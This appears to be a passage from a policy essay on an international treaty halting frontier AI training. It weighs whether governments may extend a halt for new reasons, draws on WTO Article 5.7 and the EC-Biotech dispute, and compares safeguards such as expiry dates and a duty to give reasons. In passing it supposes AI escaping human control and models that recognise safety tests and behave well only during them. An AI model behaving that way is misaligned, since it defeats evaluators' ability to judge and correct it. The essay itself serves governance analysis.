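The calculation leaves out other uses for the evidence, however. Developers also need it to reassure customers, insurers and courts about the systems they already sell. If this were worth another $500 million to the company, the safety case would pay for itself again. Universities and governments can fund safety research too, as the Swiss government did for GM crops. A guarantee of resumption would also create a bad incentive. With billions of dollars depending on the panel's decision, a company would be tempted to make its safety case persuasive instead of accurate.

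The objection seems strongest for expensive evidence about models that nobody is yet allowed to train, since such evidence has few other uses. It is much weaker for research that also makes existing models safer. Governments could reduce the problem by funding part of the work, but they might then be accused of buying the result they wanted.

### Whether the public may keep a halt for new reasons

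The simplest argument for letting people change their reasons is that they never agreed to resume. In the example, the treaty requires the panel's approval and then a vote, and a vote would be pointless if governments had to vote yes. During a three-year halt, people might also learn things they could not have known at the start, such as that fewer graduates were losing their first jobs to AI, or that they preferred schools without it. It would be strange to make them ignore this because nobody had thought of it when the treaty was drafted.

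Opponents of the halt can reply that some governments joined only because its purpose was narrow. A government that accepted a pause to prevent a loss of control might never have accepted a ban to protect jobs, and it would have a fair complaint if its agreement became the basis for one. The delay also harms people who would have benefited from better AI. Amodei, a former biologist, writes that he joined the AI field because he thought AI would speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. A halt prolonged by a separate dispute about employment could seriously harm patients waiting for such treatments.

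A continued halt may not reflect what the public wants. In the example, 34 of the 60 governments want to resume, but the halt continues because the other 26 can block them. Those 26 may represent most of the world's people or only a few. Either way, the argument that people may change their minds does not by itself justify letting a minority of governments decide.

The best defence of minority control is that training may be irreversible. Governments can lift a halt they have kept too long, though they cannot make up for the benefits people missed in the meantime. If they lift it too early, companies may train a dangerous model that others copy or steal, and no later vote can undo this. That argument justifies a high bar for ending a halt imposed for safety reasons. It also supports a high bar for some other objections, since a small group that had used AI to seize power might be impossible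 to remove. It is weaker for objections about electricity bills, which governments can deal with later.

A fair rule would let governments keep a halt for new reasons only if the majority required for a new halt would support it for those reasons. The public could still change its mind, but opponents of AI could not use the difficulty of ending the old halt to avoid winning support for a new one.

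### A trade rule for provisional bans

International trade law already has a rule for bans that governments adopt because they know too little. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health normally requires such measures to rest on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception where the scientific evidence is insufficient. Under the WTO's case law, a government that relies on it has to meet four requirements:

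- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available;
- it seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

In a 2003 dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the WTO's Appellate Body explained that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Uncertainty alone does not meet this test. If it did, a provisional ban could last forever, because scientists are almost always uncertain about something.

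The rule's best-known test was *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (EC-Biotech). The United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Community had stopped approving GM products, and that six of its member states had banned products it had already approved. In 2006, the panel of trade judges found that a general moratorium on approvals between 1999 and 2003 had caused undue delay.

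The panel dealt with the six countries' bans under Article 5.7. The Community's scientific committees had already assessed the products and had not changed their conclusions after seeing the countries' evidence. There was therefore enough evidence for a risk assessment, so the countries could not defend their bans as provisional. The panel did not decide whether GM products were safe.

A similar rule in the AI example would let governments keep a provisional halt only while the panel lacked the evidence to assess the risk. They would have to review the halt at reasonable intervals and support research while it lasted. Once the panel had enough evidence to judge the safety case, the provisional halt would lose its basis. But if the panel found that the systems were likely to escape human control, governments could replace it with a lasting ban based on that finding.

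The WTO's approach also allows for new discoveries. In a 2008 dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, the Appellate Body accepted that such discoveries could make previously sufficient evidence insufficient without overturning everything scientists had believed. For AI, this would let governments bring back a provisional halt if, say, researchers found that models could recognise safety tests and behave well only during them.

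EC-Biotech had less effect on farms than its reasoning might suggest. In 2015 the European Union changed its law to let member states ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy and social or economic effects, and more than half did. These governments no longer had to present broader objections as scientific doubts, but their farmers still could not grow the crops. An AI treaty would also need judges independent of the governments that vote on the halt, and countries might not agree to give anyone that power over something so important to their security.

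### Safeguards and what they cost

A closed list of grounds would be the most direct protection. If fear of losing control of AI were the only valid ground for keeping the halt, the twenty opponents with other reasons would not count, and the remaining six could not block a resumption. But ten of the twenty could say that they also doubted the safety case, which would bring the total to the sixteen needed to block it. A closed list therefore needs somebody who can reject a pretext, and South Australia's experience suggests that it also needs a government willing to act on the evidence. The list could also do harm if an unforeseen danger appeared. If researchers discovered, for example, that a controllable model made it easy for a few officials to run a police state, governments would have to amend the treaty before they could use this as a ground, and companies might resume training in the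 meantime.

Expiry dates prevent a minority from keeping a halt in force by doing nothing. They are dangerous if a new threat appears shortly before the deadline, when governments have no time to investigate it or organise a vote. European ministers were twice late in extending the BST ban. Farmers who gave cows the hormone during such a gap could stop giving it, but if a company started training an AI model, governments might struggle to contain the result.

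Governments could also vote separately on each new reason for continuing the halt, so that protecting jobs, preventing concentrations of power and respecting human dignity would each need a majority. This would show which objections had real support and stop several small groups from combining to block a resumption. But dangers can together justify a halt even when none is large enough to do so alone. Suppose governments would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent of some severe harm, and scientists found three new, independent ways it could happen, each with a probability of 4 per cent. Governments voting on each one separately would accept all three, although the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 per cent. They would therefore also need a final vote on the total risk.

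A duty to give reasons is the least restrictive of these safeguards. Each government that voted to keep the halt would have to explain what it objected to and what would change its mind. Developers could then offer to meet the objection, as Japan tried to do with its small whaling quota in 2014, and everyone could see how the government responded. Governments might still give insincere reasons. In an emergency, they might have only a preliminary warning, or intelligence they could not publish without revealing a source or teaching others how to build a dangerous system. If they had to explain themselves fully before acting, they might act too late. The treaty could let them submit the evidence in confidence to the technical panel and publish an explanation afterwards, though outsiders would have to trust the panel until then.

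Governments could reduce the drawback shared by all four safeguards by allowing a short emergency extension. If a quarter of the 60 governments reported a new danger, the halt could continue for 60 days and then end unless a majority renewed it. This would give governments time to investigate, but the 26 opponents in the example could easily supply the 15 governments needed. By reporting a different danger every 60 days, they could prolong the halt for a year with about six extensions. A limit of one extension a year would prevent this, but if governments used it on a false alarm and a real danger appeared a month later, they would have no emergency extension left.
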